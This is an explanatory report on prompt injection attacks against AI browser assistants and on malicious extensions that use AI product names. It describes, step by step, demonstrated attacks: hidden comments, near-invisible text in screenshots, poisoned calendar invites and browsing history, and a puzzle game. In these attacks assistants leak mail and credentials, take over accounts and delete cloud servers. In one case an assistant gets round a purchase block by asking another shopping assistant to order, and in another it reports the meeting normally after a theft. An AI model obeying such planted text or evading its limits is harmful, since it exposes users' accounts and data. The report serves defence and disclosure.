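# Prompt injection and malicious extensions in AI browsers: how attackers exploit trusted names

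## How browsers, extensions and AI assistants decide whom to trust

A browser assistant is an AI model that reads web pages and may also act for the user, for example by following links, filling in forms or sending messages. AI browsers, such as Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Google's Chrome with Gemini, have an assistant built in. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome adds similar abilities to an ordinary browser as an extension, a small program that the user installs, usually from a store. Both kinds of assistant work inside accounts where the user has already signed in, so they can often open a mailbox or place an order without a password.

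Anyone who can steer the assistant can therefore use those accounts to some extent. An attacker can write instructions into a web page and wait for an assistant to read them, or can get a malicious extension into the browser. Both methods tend to exploit a trusted name, meaning a product name, web address or on-screen label that a person, program or model accepts as proof of who is speaking or what an action does.

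### Origins and the same-origin policy

Browsers decide how far one website may trust another by comparing their origins, a rule that predates AI assistants. An origin is the scheme, host name and port that identify a website to the browser. In https://claude.ai, the scheme is https, the host name is claude.ai, and the port, which the address leaves out, is 443 by default. Two pages share an origin only if all three match. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a page at http://www.example.com. Another page on that host shares its origin, but the https version of the site, example.com without the "www", and the same host on port 8080 do not.

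The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops a page from one origin reading data that belongs to another. If a user has a bank open in one tab and a hostile site in the next, scripts on the hostile site cannot read the bank's page or the cookies that identify the customer to the bank. According to web.dev's *Same-origin policy*, a Google guide for developers, a page may generally embed material from another origin but not read it. A site can therefore display another site's page in a frame, if that other site allows it, but its scripts cannot read the frame's contents. The policy does not stop a user from copying text from one site and pasting it into another, because the user knows about the transfer and chose to make it.

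A page with a single origin can contain text by many authors. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) cites measurements in which third parties, such as advertisers, appear on 92% of pages, with a median of 66 per site among the top thousand sites. When a site loads a script from an advertising company, the browser treats whatever the script adds to the page as the site's own content. On the 1,270 real pages that Iqbal examined, the browser's standard attribution credited 58.7% of third-party elements to the site. Readers' comments carry the site's origin too. The origin is therefore good evidence of which site a page belongs to, but not of who wrote a given sentence on it.

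### What an extension may do

Extensions have more privileges than web pages but fewer than the browser itself. According to Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, browsers let extensions alter web pages by design but isolate them from other extensions and from the browser's own components.

Every extension comes with a manifest, a file in which the developer declares what the extension is and what it needs (the current format in Chrome is Manifest V3). One field holds the extension's name, which the developer writes. Google's *Declare permissions*, a page of Chrome's documentation, sets out the fields that govern access:

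- The permissions field lists browser features, such as storage or bookmarks, that the extension wants to use.
- Host permissions list the sites it may deal with, as patterns that can cover one site or every site.
- A separate list of patterns names the pages where its content scripts will run.
- Optional permissions wait until the extension is running and asks the user for them.

A content script is the part of an extension that runs inside a web page. As Google's *Content scripts* explains, it can read the page, change it and pass what it finds to the rest of the extension. On a webmail site, that would include the text of an open message. Chrome runs the script in an "isolated world", so its variables do not conflict with the page's, but the script and the page share the same document and can read each other's changes to it. The page can also use the shared document to post a message,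 which a content script can receive and forward to the rest of the extension. The extension's developer is responsible for checking who sent it.

Host permissions, together with the matching feature permissions, let an extension read a site's cookies, insert scripts at runtime, and monitor or control network requests to the site. Content scripts declared in the manifest are an exception that a reader of the manifest could miss. They need no host permission because their own lists of page patterns give them access to the matching pages.

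The network-rule permission, declarativeNetRequest, lets an extension give the browser a list of rules to apply to network traffic. A rule can block a request, redirect it to another address, or change its headers, the technical lines sent with a request or response. Ad blockers work this way. The extension never sees the traffic, which Google's *browser.declarativeNetRequest* presents as a gain in privacy. An extension can block requests without having access to the sites concerned. To redirect requests or change headers, it must also hold host permissions, according to MDN's *declarativeNetRequest*, Mozilla's reference page.

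Permission warnings show users little of this. Google's *Permissions list* gives "Block content on any page" as the warning for declarativeNetRequest. Several more powerful permissions, including those for the debugger and for control of the browser's proxy, carry the warning "Read and change all your data on all websites". A variant of declarativeNetRequest, meant for extensions that already have host access, has no warning of its own. The warnings also date from a time when only people read pages in the browser, and none of them mentions AI assistants, although an extension that can change a page can change what an assistant reads there.

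### The assistant as a confused deputy

The same-origin policy restricts scripts on web pages, but not a browser assistant, which can read one site, move to another and type there much as the user would. Wang and colleagues trace the resulting leak between sites to the assistant's interaction history, the record of instructions, pages and actions that the model receives as context at each step. When the model writes on one site, that record still includes what it read on the previous one.

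An AI assistant can leak data from one site to another even without an attacker. Suppose a page contains a frame from another site, and the user asks the assistant to summarise the page and put the summary in a text box on it. If the assistant summarises everything it can see, the outer page receives content from the frame that the browser would not let the outer page's scripts read.

An attacker can also cause this deliberately. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products in January and February 2026, using their own accounts and test pages. They demonstrated that data could be stolen across origins in Atlas's agent mode, and found the preconditions for such a theft in Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet. They conclude that in such products the same-origin policy is only as strong as the assistant's defences against injected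 instructions. OpenAI declined their report, saying that it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. That objection concerns how easily an attacker could get the model to obey, and doesn't affect the finding about what the assistant can reach. The other three products, Brave, Edge and Firefox, gave their assistants fewer powers and kept more of the browser's protection.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that someone who lacks the program's legitimate powers induces it to use them. The term dates from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true" story from the computing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept statistics. Users could also give it the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in that directory,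 and the compiler overwrote it.

Hardy argued that the compiler drew authority from both its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not keep the two apart. A user could name a file they had no permission to write to, and the compiler would write to it under its own licence. He proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it, so that a user without permission would have no reference to give the compiler. An AI assistant likewise acts with the user's authority while reading text from whoever wrote the page, but it is much harder to attach permission to a sentence than to a file.

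### Prompt injection, forged prompts and fake interfaces

Prompt injection means getting a model to follow an attacker's instructions by placing them in content it reads. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term for the mixing of trusted and untrusted content in one context. He modelled it on SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an ordinary field on a website. For example, a job candidate without access to a recruiter's screening model can hide an instruction in their CV for the model to approve them.

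Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, but the fix for SQL injection doesn't work on it. A developer can mark part of a database query as data, and the database will then never run it as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no such division between data and commands. A model receives a sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts the next one. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and doubts that anyone will ever fully remove the flaw.

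Vendors use tags to separate their own instructions, the user's request and "tool" output, such as the contents of a page, and train the model to rank them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to infer, from a model's internal activity, which role it assigns to a passage. When they put text in the style of a user's message under the tag for tool output, the classifiers still rated it as user text, with an average probability of 76–88% in four open-weight models. Across 1,000 attempts to hijack an assistant that was summarising web pages, the success rate rose from 2% for the injected commands that registered least as user text to 70% for those that registered most. The four models have only 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest commercial ones. But the results suggest that a tag alone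 is weak protection, because the model identifies a passage's role partly from its style, which the attacker controls.

A forged prompt is an attacker's instruction delivered through the channel reserved for the user or the vendor, so the assistant treats it as a genuine request. Unlike prompt injection, it does not depend on the model misjudging a text. An extension might change the words in the chat box after the user has typed them, or a script might send a message over a connection meant for the vendor's own website. Because the text arrives marked as coming from the user or vendor, even a model that could perfectly separate user instructions from web page text would treat it as genuine. The fault lies in the program that let the message in, so teaching the model to ignore commands in web pages does not fix it.

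An extension can draw a panel that looks like the AI assistant's, and a user may type a private question or a password into it without any model being involved. Unit 42 researchers showed that an extension could also take over Chrome's real Gemini panel, a flaw that Google fixed in January 2026. They warned that attackers could use the flaw to show phishing content in the real panel, which is worse because people have good reason to trust that part of the browser.

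### Three kinds of trusted name

People looking for an assistant in an extension store rely largely on the product name. The developer sets that name in the extension's manifest, and nothing in the name field links a well-known brand to the company that owns it. The store decides whether to check that link.

Programs decide whom to trust by origin, which is harder to fake because the browser reports it, not the page. But a message from the right origin may not come from the site's owner, since third-party scripts and content scripts can also run in a genuine page. A page's privileges also depend on where it loads. In Unit 42's demonstration, the Gemini address in a tab was an ordinary web page that extensions are allowed to alter, while in the panel the same address was a privileged component with access to local files and the camera.

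The model relies on labels. Some assistants work from screenshots and others from text, which often comes from the accessibility tree, a simplified description of the page that browsers maintain for screen readers. The tree lists each element's role and label. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) gives the example of a form field for a weight in kilograms that takes more than 100 lines of page code but only two lines in the tree. However, the page's author supplies the label, and an element can do something its label does not mention. Iqbal notes that a hidden form field is missing from the tree but is still sent with the form. The browser tracks which party's frame a button sits in and where its form will send data, but in the version that reaches the model, a third party's advertisement and the shop's own checkout button both appear only as text.

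### One request, step by step

Suppose a user has signed in to webmail in one tab, opens a recipe blog in another and asks the assistant to summarise the page. If nobody interferes, the assistant sends a copy of the page to the model with the request, then shows the user the summary. It doesn't open the mailbox, although it could.

A web-page attacker controls some of the content the assistant reads but nothing in the browser itself. The attacker could be the page's owner, an advertiser with a frame on the page, or a stranger who left a comment. An extension attacker has code running in the browser, either because the user installed a malicious extension or because the attacker bought or hijacked a legitimate one. Much of the research on defences deals only with web-page attackers. Iqbal's threat model and the one in *SPIDES* (2026), another design for securing browser assistants, both assume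 that the browser and the software around the model are trustworthy. An extension that rewrites the user's request undermines that assumption.

| Stage of the request | Web-page attacker | Extension attacker |
|---|---|---|
| The user installs the assistant or opens its panel | No way in | Offers a lookalike under a known product name, or draws a fake panel |
| The user types the request | No way in | Alters the words or sends others: a forged prompt |
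| The assistant copies the blog page | Has left instructions in the post, a comment or an advertisement: prompt injection | Adds instructions to the page with a content script |
| The model reads the request and the page together | Benefits if the model takes page text for the user's | Benefits in the same way |
| The assistant opens another site, such as the mailbox | Borrows the user's signed-in session through the confused deputy | Does the same, and can relabel buttons on sites it has access to |
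| The assistant asks for confirmation, a request that the user approve an action | Can make the action look like part of the task | Can change the wording, if the request appears inside a web page |
| The assistant writes its answer | Collects data if the assistant posts it to a page the attacker can read | Reads the answer, if it appears in a page the extension can access |

Content on a web page can be enough on its own to let an attacker reach a user's mailbox. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib, researchers at the rival browser company Brave, demonstrated this on Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*. Their demonstration, the first well-known case, began with a request to summarise a Reddit page.

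An extension with access to every site could read the user's email directly, so it would have little need for an assistant. An assistant is more useful to an extension with narrow permissions, because the assistant can reach accounts and device features that the user never allowed the extension to access.

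## Web pages that give the assistant orders

### Brave's tests of Comet

In the demonstration that Chaikin and Sahib published in August 2025, a user opened a Reddit post in Comet and clicked the assistant's summary button. The researchers had left a comment under the post with instructions for the assistant, hidden behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it. The user saw nothing unusual, but the assistant still received the instructions because Comet passed the text of the page straight to the model.

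The assistant did the rest without any action from the user after the first click. It left Reddit, opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It then requested a one-time login code at a variant of Perplexity's web address, which the browser treated as a separate site where the user had not signed in. It found the code in the user's Gmail, where the user was already signed in. Finally, it posted the email address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could read them and take over the Perplexity account.

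Comet had sent the model the page and the user's request without distinguishing them, so a stranger's comment carried the same weight as the user's own words. Perplexity's login system also treated anyone who could produce the emailed code as the owner of the mailbox. That is reasonable as long as nothing with access to the mailbox will give the code to a stranger, but an AI browser can be tricked into doing so. The attacker didn't need a website, because Reddit both delivered the instructions and received the stolen data.

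Perplexity released a first fix on July 27, 2025, two days after Brave reported the flaw. Brave's researchers retested it the next day and found the fix incomplete. By August 13 the flaw appeared to be closed, and they published their findings a week later. They then added a note to the post saying that further testing had shown Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack. Brave was building a competing assistant, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and repeatedly worked to fix it, so there is little doubt that it was real.

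*Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, published by Chaikin and Sahib on October 21, 2025, described two more demonstrations. One targeted Comet, which lets users take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. The researchers placed instructions in an image, in a colour so close to the background that a person would not notice them. Comet extracted the words, probably with text-recognition software, and passed them to the model along with the user's question. A filter that checks only the text of the page would miss these instructions.

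The second demonstration used Fellou, a smaller AI browser that somewhat resisted hidden instructions but followed visible ones. The user didn't have to ask for a summary, because Fellou sent the page to its model as soon as the user told the assistant to go there. Hiding the text therefore helps an attacker avoid the user's attention, but the model may follow visible instructions just as readily. Brave had reported the Fellou flaw two months before publication and the screenshot flaw three weeks before. Its published timeline records no fix for either.

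### An audit before launch

Perplexity had reason to expect these findings. It had hired the security company Trail of Bits to attack Comet before the browser's launch, and the auditors did so in April 2025, three months before Brave's report. Trail of Bits published the results in February 2026 as *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*. In each of the five attacks the auditors built, a user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

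The attacks used four techniques, often in combination. A page could include instructions on how to summarise it, which the assistant often followed because summarising was its task. It could present the theft as a security check, such as a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to tell people from bots. It could also imitate a message from the system or one from the user. These imitations were still prompt injection, not forged prompts, because the text arrived as part of a web page.

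Several of the attacks relied on misleading web addresses. The page asked the assistant to fetch what sounded like the site's own material, such as one part of an article split into pieces. The address redirected to Gmail, and the assistant copied what it found there and delivered it as though it were the missing part of the article. It accepted the page's description of the link and continued even after the link led to a different site. Browsers always track the origin of the page they load, but the product did not use that information to stop the transfer.

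Another attack used two web pages. On the first, the attacker wrote a fake message from the user, apologising for choosing the wrong page and directing the assistant to the second. It also said the assistant had permission to share personal information with the attacker's site. The second page relied on that permission. Trail of Bits compares this to privilege escalation, in which an intruder uses limited access to gain wider access, although here the attacker only had to claim to have permission.

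In the oddest result, a false system warning that threatened to shut down the assistant worked only when it contained a few accidental misspellings. When the auditors corrected them, the assistant identified the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models identify who is speaking partly by style. It also means that an assistant's refusal of one wording is poor evidence that it will refuse another.

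Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credited the audit with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Yet Brave's Reddit demonstration, which also used a summary request to reach Gmail, worked that July. Perplexity may well have blocked the attacks it was shown, but the weakness they all exploited remained.

### PleaseFix

Researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, coined the name PleaseFix for a family of attacks on browser assistants. The name plays on ClickFix, a scam in which a fake error message persuades a person to paste a harmful command into their own computer. In PleaseFix, the assistant takes the person's place. Zenity (2026) announced the first demonstrations, on Comet, on March 3. In August, its researchers demonstrated attacks on five products at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas.

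The Comet attack started with a calendar invitation disguised as a normal meeting request. When the user asked the assistant to accept it, instructions in the invitation directed the assistant to the attacker's website, which contained more instructions. In one version, the assistant then opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker. In another, it used the unlocked extension of the user's password manager, 1Password, to take over the account and lock the user out. The assistant still reported on the meeting as expected.

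According to Zenity, the theft of files took less than a minute, and Comet produced internal safety warnings during the attack, but only after the data had left the machine. So Comet could recognise the attack to some extent, but nothing made the assistant wait for the result of the safety check before acting.

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* sets out what carried each attack and how far it went:

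| Product | What carried the attack | What the assistant did |
|---|---|---|
| Comet | A calendar invitation | Sent local files to the attacker; took over the user's 1Password account |
| Claude in Chrome | An email | Copied the user's Gmail; shared their whole Google Drive; took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts |
| ChatGPT Atlas | A link under a popular social media post | Sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp; ordered goods on Amazon for delivery to the attacker |
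| ChatGPT Atlas | False entries in the browsing history | Gave the attacker access to a private code repository on GitHub |
| Chrome with Gemini | False entries in the browsing history | Deleted running servers in the user's Amazon cloud account |
| Edge with Copilot | False entries in the browsing history | Leaked the user's private browsing history |

Zenity calls the attacks "zero-click", meaning that the user does not have to click on anything harmful or approve anything further, but most of them did need the user to ask for something. The Claude attack began when the user asked for a summary of the inbox. In the WhatsApp case, according to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X, and a comment on the post diverted the assistant. Planting false history does take one click, by either the user or the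 assistant.

Email and calendar invitations let attackers choose their targets. Brave's Reddit comment could affect only people who happened to open that post in Comet and ask about it. An attacker can send an invitation directly to a chosen person, and reading invitations is part of what that person wants the assistant to do. Avoiding suspicious websites doesn't protect against this kind of attack.

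Once Claude had read the email, it could use a tool that runs code inside any page the user has open. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers got past Claude's safeguards by disguising their code as a routine software component. To take over accounts, the attacker started a sign-in or password reset on Slack or X, and the assistant watched Gmail for the verification code and passed it on. Brave exploited the same weakness in Perplexity's login a year earlier.

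The attack on Claude succeeded even in the mode where the assistant asks before acting. A confirmation protects the user only if the request makes clear what the action will do, and it is hard to see how a user could have judged whether an innocent-looking software component was safe.

The Amazon case shows another way round a safeguard. Atlas filled the shopping cart and changed the delivery address, but OpenAI's restrictions on what it could click stopped it from pressing the final purchase button. It then asked Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order on the user's card. Rufus also became a confused deputy, because it could not distinguish the attacker's request, relayed by Atlas, from the customer's own.

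Some assistants consult the browsing history to learn what the user has been doing, and they assume it is accurate. Zenity's researchers found that an attacker could use a 16-year-old browser feature to add false entries. These stay until the user clears the history, so a single visit can influence requests made much later, on unrelated sites. The attack is harder to trace because the page that planted the entry may have been closed long before the assistant acts on it.

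Other demonstrations reached programs on the user's own computer. Developers often run databases and tools at an address called localhost, which only their own machine can reach, so they leave these programs lightly protected. A browser assistant runs on that machine and can reach them too. Comet opened localhost without restriction, which let the attacker take full control of the machine through two local AI programs. Google and Microsoft had tried to block their assistants from localhost, but Zenity got around both blocks. It used Gemini to take control of the computer through a programming notebook, and Edge's assistant to corrupt a database.

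### BioShocking

In June 2026 the browser security company LayerX published an attack on six assistants: those built into the Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma browsers, and Claude's Chrome extension. LayerX called the attack BioShocking, after a video game whose hero is manipulated into accepting a false reality. In the demonstration, the user asked the assistant to play a puzzle game on a web page. The game rewarded plainly wrong answers, which taught the assistant that the usual rules did not apply there.

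The last step of the puzzle was to open an address, supposedly within the game, and copy some text. The address led to a repository on GitHub, where the user was signed in, and the text was a set of login credentials. All six assistants copied the credentials and handed them over as the solution. The credentials were in a harmless file that LayerX had prepared for the test. LayerX says an attacker could use the same method to change passwords or install malware, but it demonstrated only the copying of credentials.

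LayerX says the assistants stopped applying their safety rules because they treated the situation as fiction. That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because LayerX doesn't report testing the same assistants on the same redirect without the game. Trail of Bits had obtained private email from Comet with a very similar redirect and no game, so the misleading address may explain much of the result. In both cases the assistant accepted a page's description of what an action meant, but a file of passwords is just as useful to whoever receives it when a page describes it as the answer to a puzzle.

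BioShocking is less alarming than the attacks that begin with an inbox summary, because fewer people will ask an assistant to play a game. The breadth of the result matters more, since none of the assistants in the six products, each from a different company, recognised the final step as theft.

### How the vendors responded

According to LayerX's table of responses to BioShocking, OpenAI fixed the flaw, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and Anthropic's attempted fix failed. Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never replied.

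The table gives no details of OpenAI's fix. According to TweakTown's *Security researchers trick AI browsers into revealing passwords using BioShock-inspired prompt injection*, the fix makes Atlas ask users for confirmation before it reads from accounts they are signed in to. This is weak evidence because it comes from an automated question-and-answer feature on a news site. But it matches the first remedy LayerX recommends to vendors, which is to require the user's approval before the assistant reads from a repository, mailbox or password manager.

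If the account is accurate, the confirmation comes earlier than in Brave's 2025 example, which was to ask just before sending an email. Asking before the assistant reads anything private is safer, because the assistant cannot leak a mailbox it has never seen. But this would interrupt the user much more often, since reading private pages is a large part of what people want these products to do.

PleaseFix drew similarly mixed replies. Perplexity added a hard limit to keep Comet away from local files, enforced by the browser whatever the model decides. Zenity got past it twice by writing file addresses in forms the filter did not recognise. Particle.news' *Researchers Detail Calendar-Invite Hijacks in Agentic Browsers After Comet Fix*, a news digest, dates the original report to October 22, 2025 and the first fix to January 23, 2026, with a further patch in February. The limit failed because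 of gaps in a list of addresses, an ordinary programming error that is much easier to repair than a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it processes.

1Password said the cause lay in Comet, not in its own product, and Zenity agreed that the attack exploited no flaw in the password manager. Anything acting as the user can use an extension that is left unlocked for convenience. 1Password still published an advisory and added settings to protect its users.

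SecurityWeek reported in August 2026 that the PleaseFix attacks on OpenAI's Atlas and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome remained unpatched. OpenAI had acknowledged its report in January. Anthropic, which received reports in December and January, had classed them as "informative", a label that companies use for findings they consider useful but do not plan to treat as a flaw. Zenity says that some vendors patched quickly and others regarded the behaviour as intended. The second response is little comfort to a user who has lost an account, but it has some merit, because these products are meant to read a message on one site and act on another, and no patch can remove that ability while leaving them useful.

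For Atlas the question soon lapsed. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reported on August 7 that OpenAI would shut the browser down two days later.

### From 2025 to 2026

The attacks are older than their publication dates suggest. LayerX submitted most of its BioShocking reports in October 2025, the month Atlas came out, and published eight months later. Zenity also reported its Comet findings that October. Much of the research published in 2026 therefore describes products as they were around the turn of the year. It cannot show how well the versions available at publication would have resisted the attacks, except where someone repeated the tests.

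Some of the growth in damage also reflects what researchers chose to try. Trail of Bits could already take a user's email in April 2025, before Comet was on the market. Later teams targeted password vaults, cloud servers and control of the whole machine, partly because the products could do more and partly because nobody had tried these attacks before.

In August 2025, Brave urged companies to separate the user's words from the page's, check each action against the user's request, ask for confirmation before sensitive steps, and keep browsing by the assistant separate from ordinary browsing. Sahib writes in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of these recommendations in Atlas. At launch, Atlas could work without access to the user's accounts, and it required the user to watch it on some sensitive sites. Fortune (2025) quoted Willison's complaint that the main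 defence seemed to be "expecting the user to carefully watch" the assistant at all times.

Vendors also became more candid about how long the problem would last. Perplexity had treated Brave's first report as a bug to fix within days. By December 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that prompt injection might never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*).

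Chaikin spoke at Black Hat in August 2026, a year after publishing the Reddit attack he had found. A summary by the security company Aviatrix says he presented prompt injection attacks on Comet, Atlas and Opera's AI browser. By then, the vendors had added warnings to the model's standing instructions, put tags around web content and begun asking users for approval. The attacks still worked because the models could not reliably tell a user's instructions from a web page's.

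### Attacks on real users

Everything described so far was the work of researchers. There is less evidence that criminals use the same methods. Unit 42 surveyed live websites and found instructions that people had planted for AI systems to read, which shows that injection has been attempted outside the laboratory. To establish that a user was harmed, an investigator would also need to know that an assistant read the page, obeyed the instructions and did something in the user's account.

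The lack of well-documented victims is only weak reassurance, because victims would be hard to document even if the attacks were common. Zenity points out that the assistant acts as the user, so its actions look legitimate in a site's logs, and there is no malware or suspicious download to find. In the calendar attack, the user also received the answer they had asked for.

Zenity uncovered a live campaign that used planted instructions to steal credentials, though it targeted AI agents on developers' computers, not browser assistants. The attackers worked through skills.sh, a public registry of "skills", which are packages of instructions that people add to an agent to teach it a task. They copied legitimate skills, let the copies build up a clean record, and then added instructions for the agent to search for login keys and cloud credentials and send them out. Developers trusted the skills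 for their familiar names and good history, but neither was evidence that the latest version was safe. The affected family of skills had been installed well over a million times when Zenity disclosed the campaign, though the number of people who lost credentials is likely to be much smaller. Vercel, which owns the registry, and GitHub removed the listings within hours.

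## Malicious extensions that borrow the names of known AI products

Attacks on real users are much easier to document when they come through extensions than through web pages. The Chrome Web Store shows roughly how many people use each extension, and researchers can download a suspicious one, read its code and watch where it sends data. In the main cases of 2025 and 2026, attackers used the name of an AI product to persuade people to install an extension, and several then copied what they typed into the real product. The attackers rarely tried to deceive an AI model.

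### The AITOPIA imitations

AITOPIA makes an extension that adds a sidebar to any web page for chatting with several well-known models. According to OX Security's *900K Users Compromised*, two malicious copies of it were in the Chrome Web Store at the end of December 2025. One, "Chat GPT for Chrome with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet & DeepSeek AI", had more than 600,000 users. The other, "AI Sidebar with Deepseek, ChatGPT, Claude and more", had more than 300,000. Both titles used the names of well-known models that people were likely to search for.

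OX Security reported both extensions to Google on December 29, and they were still available when it published its findings. Security Boulevard covered those findings before the end of the month in *Widely Used Malicious Extensions Steal ChatGPT, DeepSeek Conversations* (2025). The extensions were no longer in the Chrome Web Store by the time SecurityWeek published *Chrome Extensions With 900,000 Downloads Caught Stealing AI Chats*.

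Microsoft later traced the attack from the store listing to the stolen conversations, in an analysis that eWeek's *Microsoft Alert* (2026) covered on March 6. The operators studied genuine assistants such as AITOPIA, then copied their branding, permission requests and the way they worked. A single listing reached both Chrome and Edge, because Edge also accepts extensions from the Chrome Web Store. The copies needed permission to read every website. Any sidebar that works on every page needs the same broad access, so the request did not distinguish a copy from the original.

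The extension then asked the user for permission to collect anonymous analytics. OX Security found that agreeing started the theft. Microsoft found that refusing gave only temporary protection, because later updates turned the collection back on.

From then on, the extension checked the address of each page the user visited. If the address contained "chatgpt" or "deepseek", it copied the user's messages and the model's replies from the page. It stored them on the user's computer with an identifier for that user, sent them to the attackers' server every 30 minutes and then deleted the local copy. It also sent the addresses of all open tabs. An address can reveal a search query or the name of an internal company system, and some contain session tokens, which can give someone else access to an account.

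OX Security says the extensions took complete conversations, while Microsoft says they took excerpts. Even excerpts could do harm because people paste source code, legal questions and business plans into these chats. Microsoft's security software recorded activity by the extensions in more than 20,000 enterprise tenants, the accounts through which organisations use its services.

Users were on the real ChatGPT or DeepSeek site when this happened, so checking the web address would not have helped them. The same-origin policy did not protect them either, because they had given the extension permission to access the page. Their mistake came earlier, when they took a product name and a familiar sidebar as evidence of who had written the extension.

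AITOPIA stores the chats people hold through its sidebar and discloses this in its privacy policy. The copies also took conversations people held directly on the ChatGPT and DeepSeek sites, which AITOPIA's extension does not do. The copies' privacy policies mentioned AITOPIA, so a cautious user who looked up the name would have found a real company. Uninstalling one copy opened a new tab that promoted the other.

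The figure of 900,000 is the sum of the two extensions' user counts in the store. Some people may have installed both, and others may never have opened ChatGPT or DeepSeek in that browser, so the figure is an estimate of how many people were exposed. Neither company has published how many people's conversations the attackers took.

### Thirty extensions with an interface on a remote server

LayerX, the company behind the BioShocking demonstration, found another attack on real users, with more extensions but fewer users in total. Kahllon's *AiFrame*, a LayerX report of February 2026, describes 30 extensions that posed as AI assistants and had more than 260,000 users between them. They had different names and listings but shared the same code, permissions and servers, so Kahllon attributes them to a single operation.

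TechRadar's *Fake Chrome AI extensions targeted over 300,000 users to steal emails* gave a higher total than the individual counts for the 32 entries in Kahllon's list, which add up to about 267,000. The most popular extension was "Gemini AI Sidebar", with 80,000 users, followed by "AI Assistant" and "AI Sidebar" with 50,000 each and "ChatGPT Translate" with 30,000. Six extensions accounted for about 90% of the users. A famous name did not guarantee many users: "Grok" had 261 and "Llama" 147. "AI Assistant" had a generic name in the store but loaded an interface from an address that included "claude".

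Chrome's rules are supposed to let reviewers see all of an extension's code. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) explains that under Manifest V3, an extension may run only the code in the package its developer submits to the store, not code it downloads later. The LayerX extensions got round the purpose of this rule by covering the current page with a full-screen frame when the user opened the assistant. Everything in the frame, including the chat box and buttons, came from the operators' server.

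The same-origin policy would normally stop the framed page from reading the page around it, but the extension could read that page and pass on its contents. On request, it used a content script to extract the current tab's title and text and sent them to the framed page. The operators' server could then receive the text of whatever the user was reading, including pages that required a login. The framed page could also request that the extension start speech recognition and return a transcript, although the browser's microphone permissions might prevent this.

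The operators could therefore change what the user saw, and when the extension collected data, by editing a page on their own server, without submitting an update to the store. A reviewer could read the code that carried out the remote page's instructions, but could not know what those instructions would be the following month. The operators could not give an extension new permissions this way, but these extensions already had access to every site.

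Fifteen of the extensions had an extra content script for Gmail, even though some of them claimed to do nothing with email. The script read the messages on the screen and sometimes drafts. When the user asked for a summary or a suggested reply, the extension sent the text to the operators' servers. The Daily Star's *260k users exposed as fake Chrome extensions steal data* reported that the campaign also harvested login credentials. Kahllon's technical account describes extensions collecting page text, email and speech, but not passwords, although an email can contain one.

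Many legitimate assistants also load part of their interface from a server and send it the text of a page, since the model usually runs there, so this design alone does not prove malice. The stronger evidence is how the operators hid who they were. They published the same product under dozens of names, gave each one a web address matching the brand it imitated, and set up a company website where nothing worked.

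Google removed "Gemini AI Sidebar" from the store on February 6, 2025. Two weeks later, the operators uploaded an identical copy as "AI Sidebar", which gained 50,000 users. The campaign had therefore been running for at least a year when LayerX described it. The Daily Star found several of the extensions still in the store.

### The fake Perplexity extension

On June 29, 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported another attack on real users that used an extension called "Search for perplexity ai". The extension used branding similar to Perplexity's and a lookalike web address, but had no connection with Perplexity. Once installed, it made itself the browser's default search engine under the label "Perplexity Search".

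According to Microsoft, whenever the user searched from the address bar, the browser sent the query to the attackers' server, which recorded it along with the user's IP address and browser details. A rule in the extension then redirected the browser to a real search engine, so the user got the results they expected. The extension included rules for Perplexity, Google and Bing, but only the Perplexity rules were switched on.

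The extension captured unfinished searches as well as finished ones. Browsers request suggestions from the default search engine while the user is typing, and these requests also went to the attackers. Their server could therefore receive words that the user deleted before pressing Enter. It could also receive text pasted into the address bar by mistake, which happens often.

The extension redirected traffic using declarativeNetRequest, which hides the traffic from the extension itself. This did not protect the data, because the redirection sent it straight to a server the attackers controlled.

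Microsoft had unusually good evidence of intent because the operators had left a copy of their server's code in the extension, and that code recorded every incoming request. Microsoft found no proof that the extension stole passwords, and did not say how many people had installed it.

Google removed the extension from the store after Microsoft reported it, but Malwarebytes' *Fake Perplexity Chrome extension spies on your searches* (2026) warned that people who had already installed it still had to uninstall it themselves. Because several extensions can have the same name, Malwarebytes advised users to compare the extension's 32-character identifier with the one on the developer's official website.

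Seetharam and colleagues had already described this method in an extension called "Perplexity Search", which sent queries through a different server before passing them to the real Perplexity. They also noted that Perplexity's official extension uses the same browser setting to add its search engine to the address bar. A user would therefore expect the genuine product to change the search engine. In both fakes, the real results page gave the user further reason to believe that nothing was wrong.

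They argue that such theft may become more valuable as people switch from short search terms to longer questions for AI models. A paragraph about a user's symptoms, job and family reveals more than a search for a disease.

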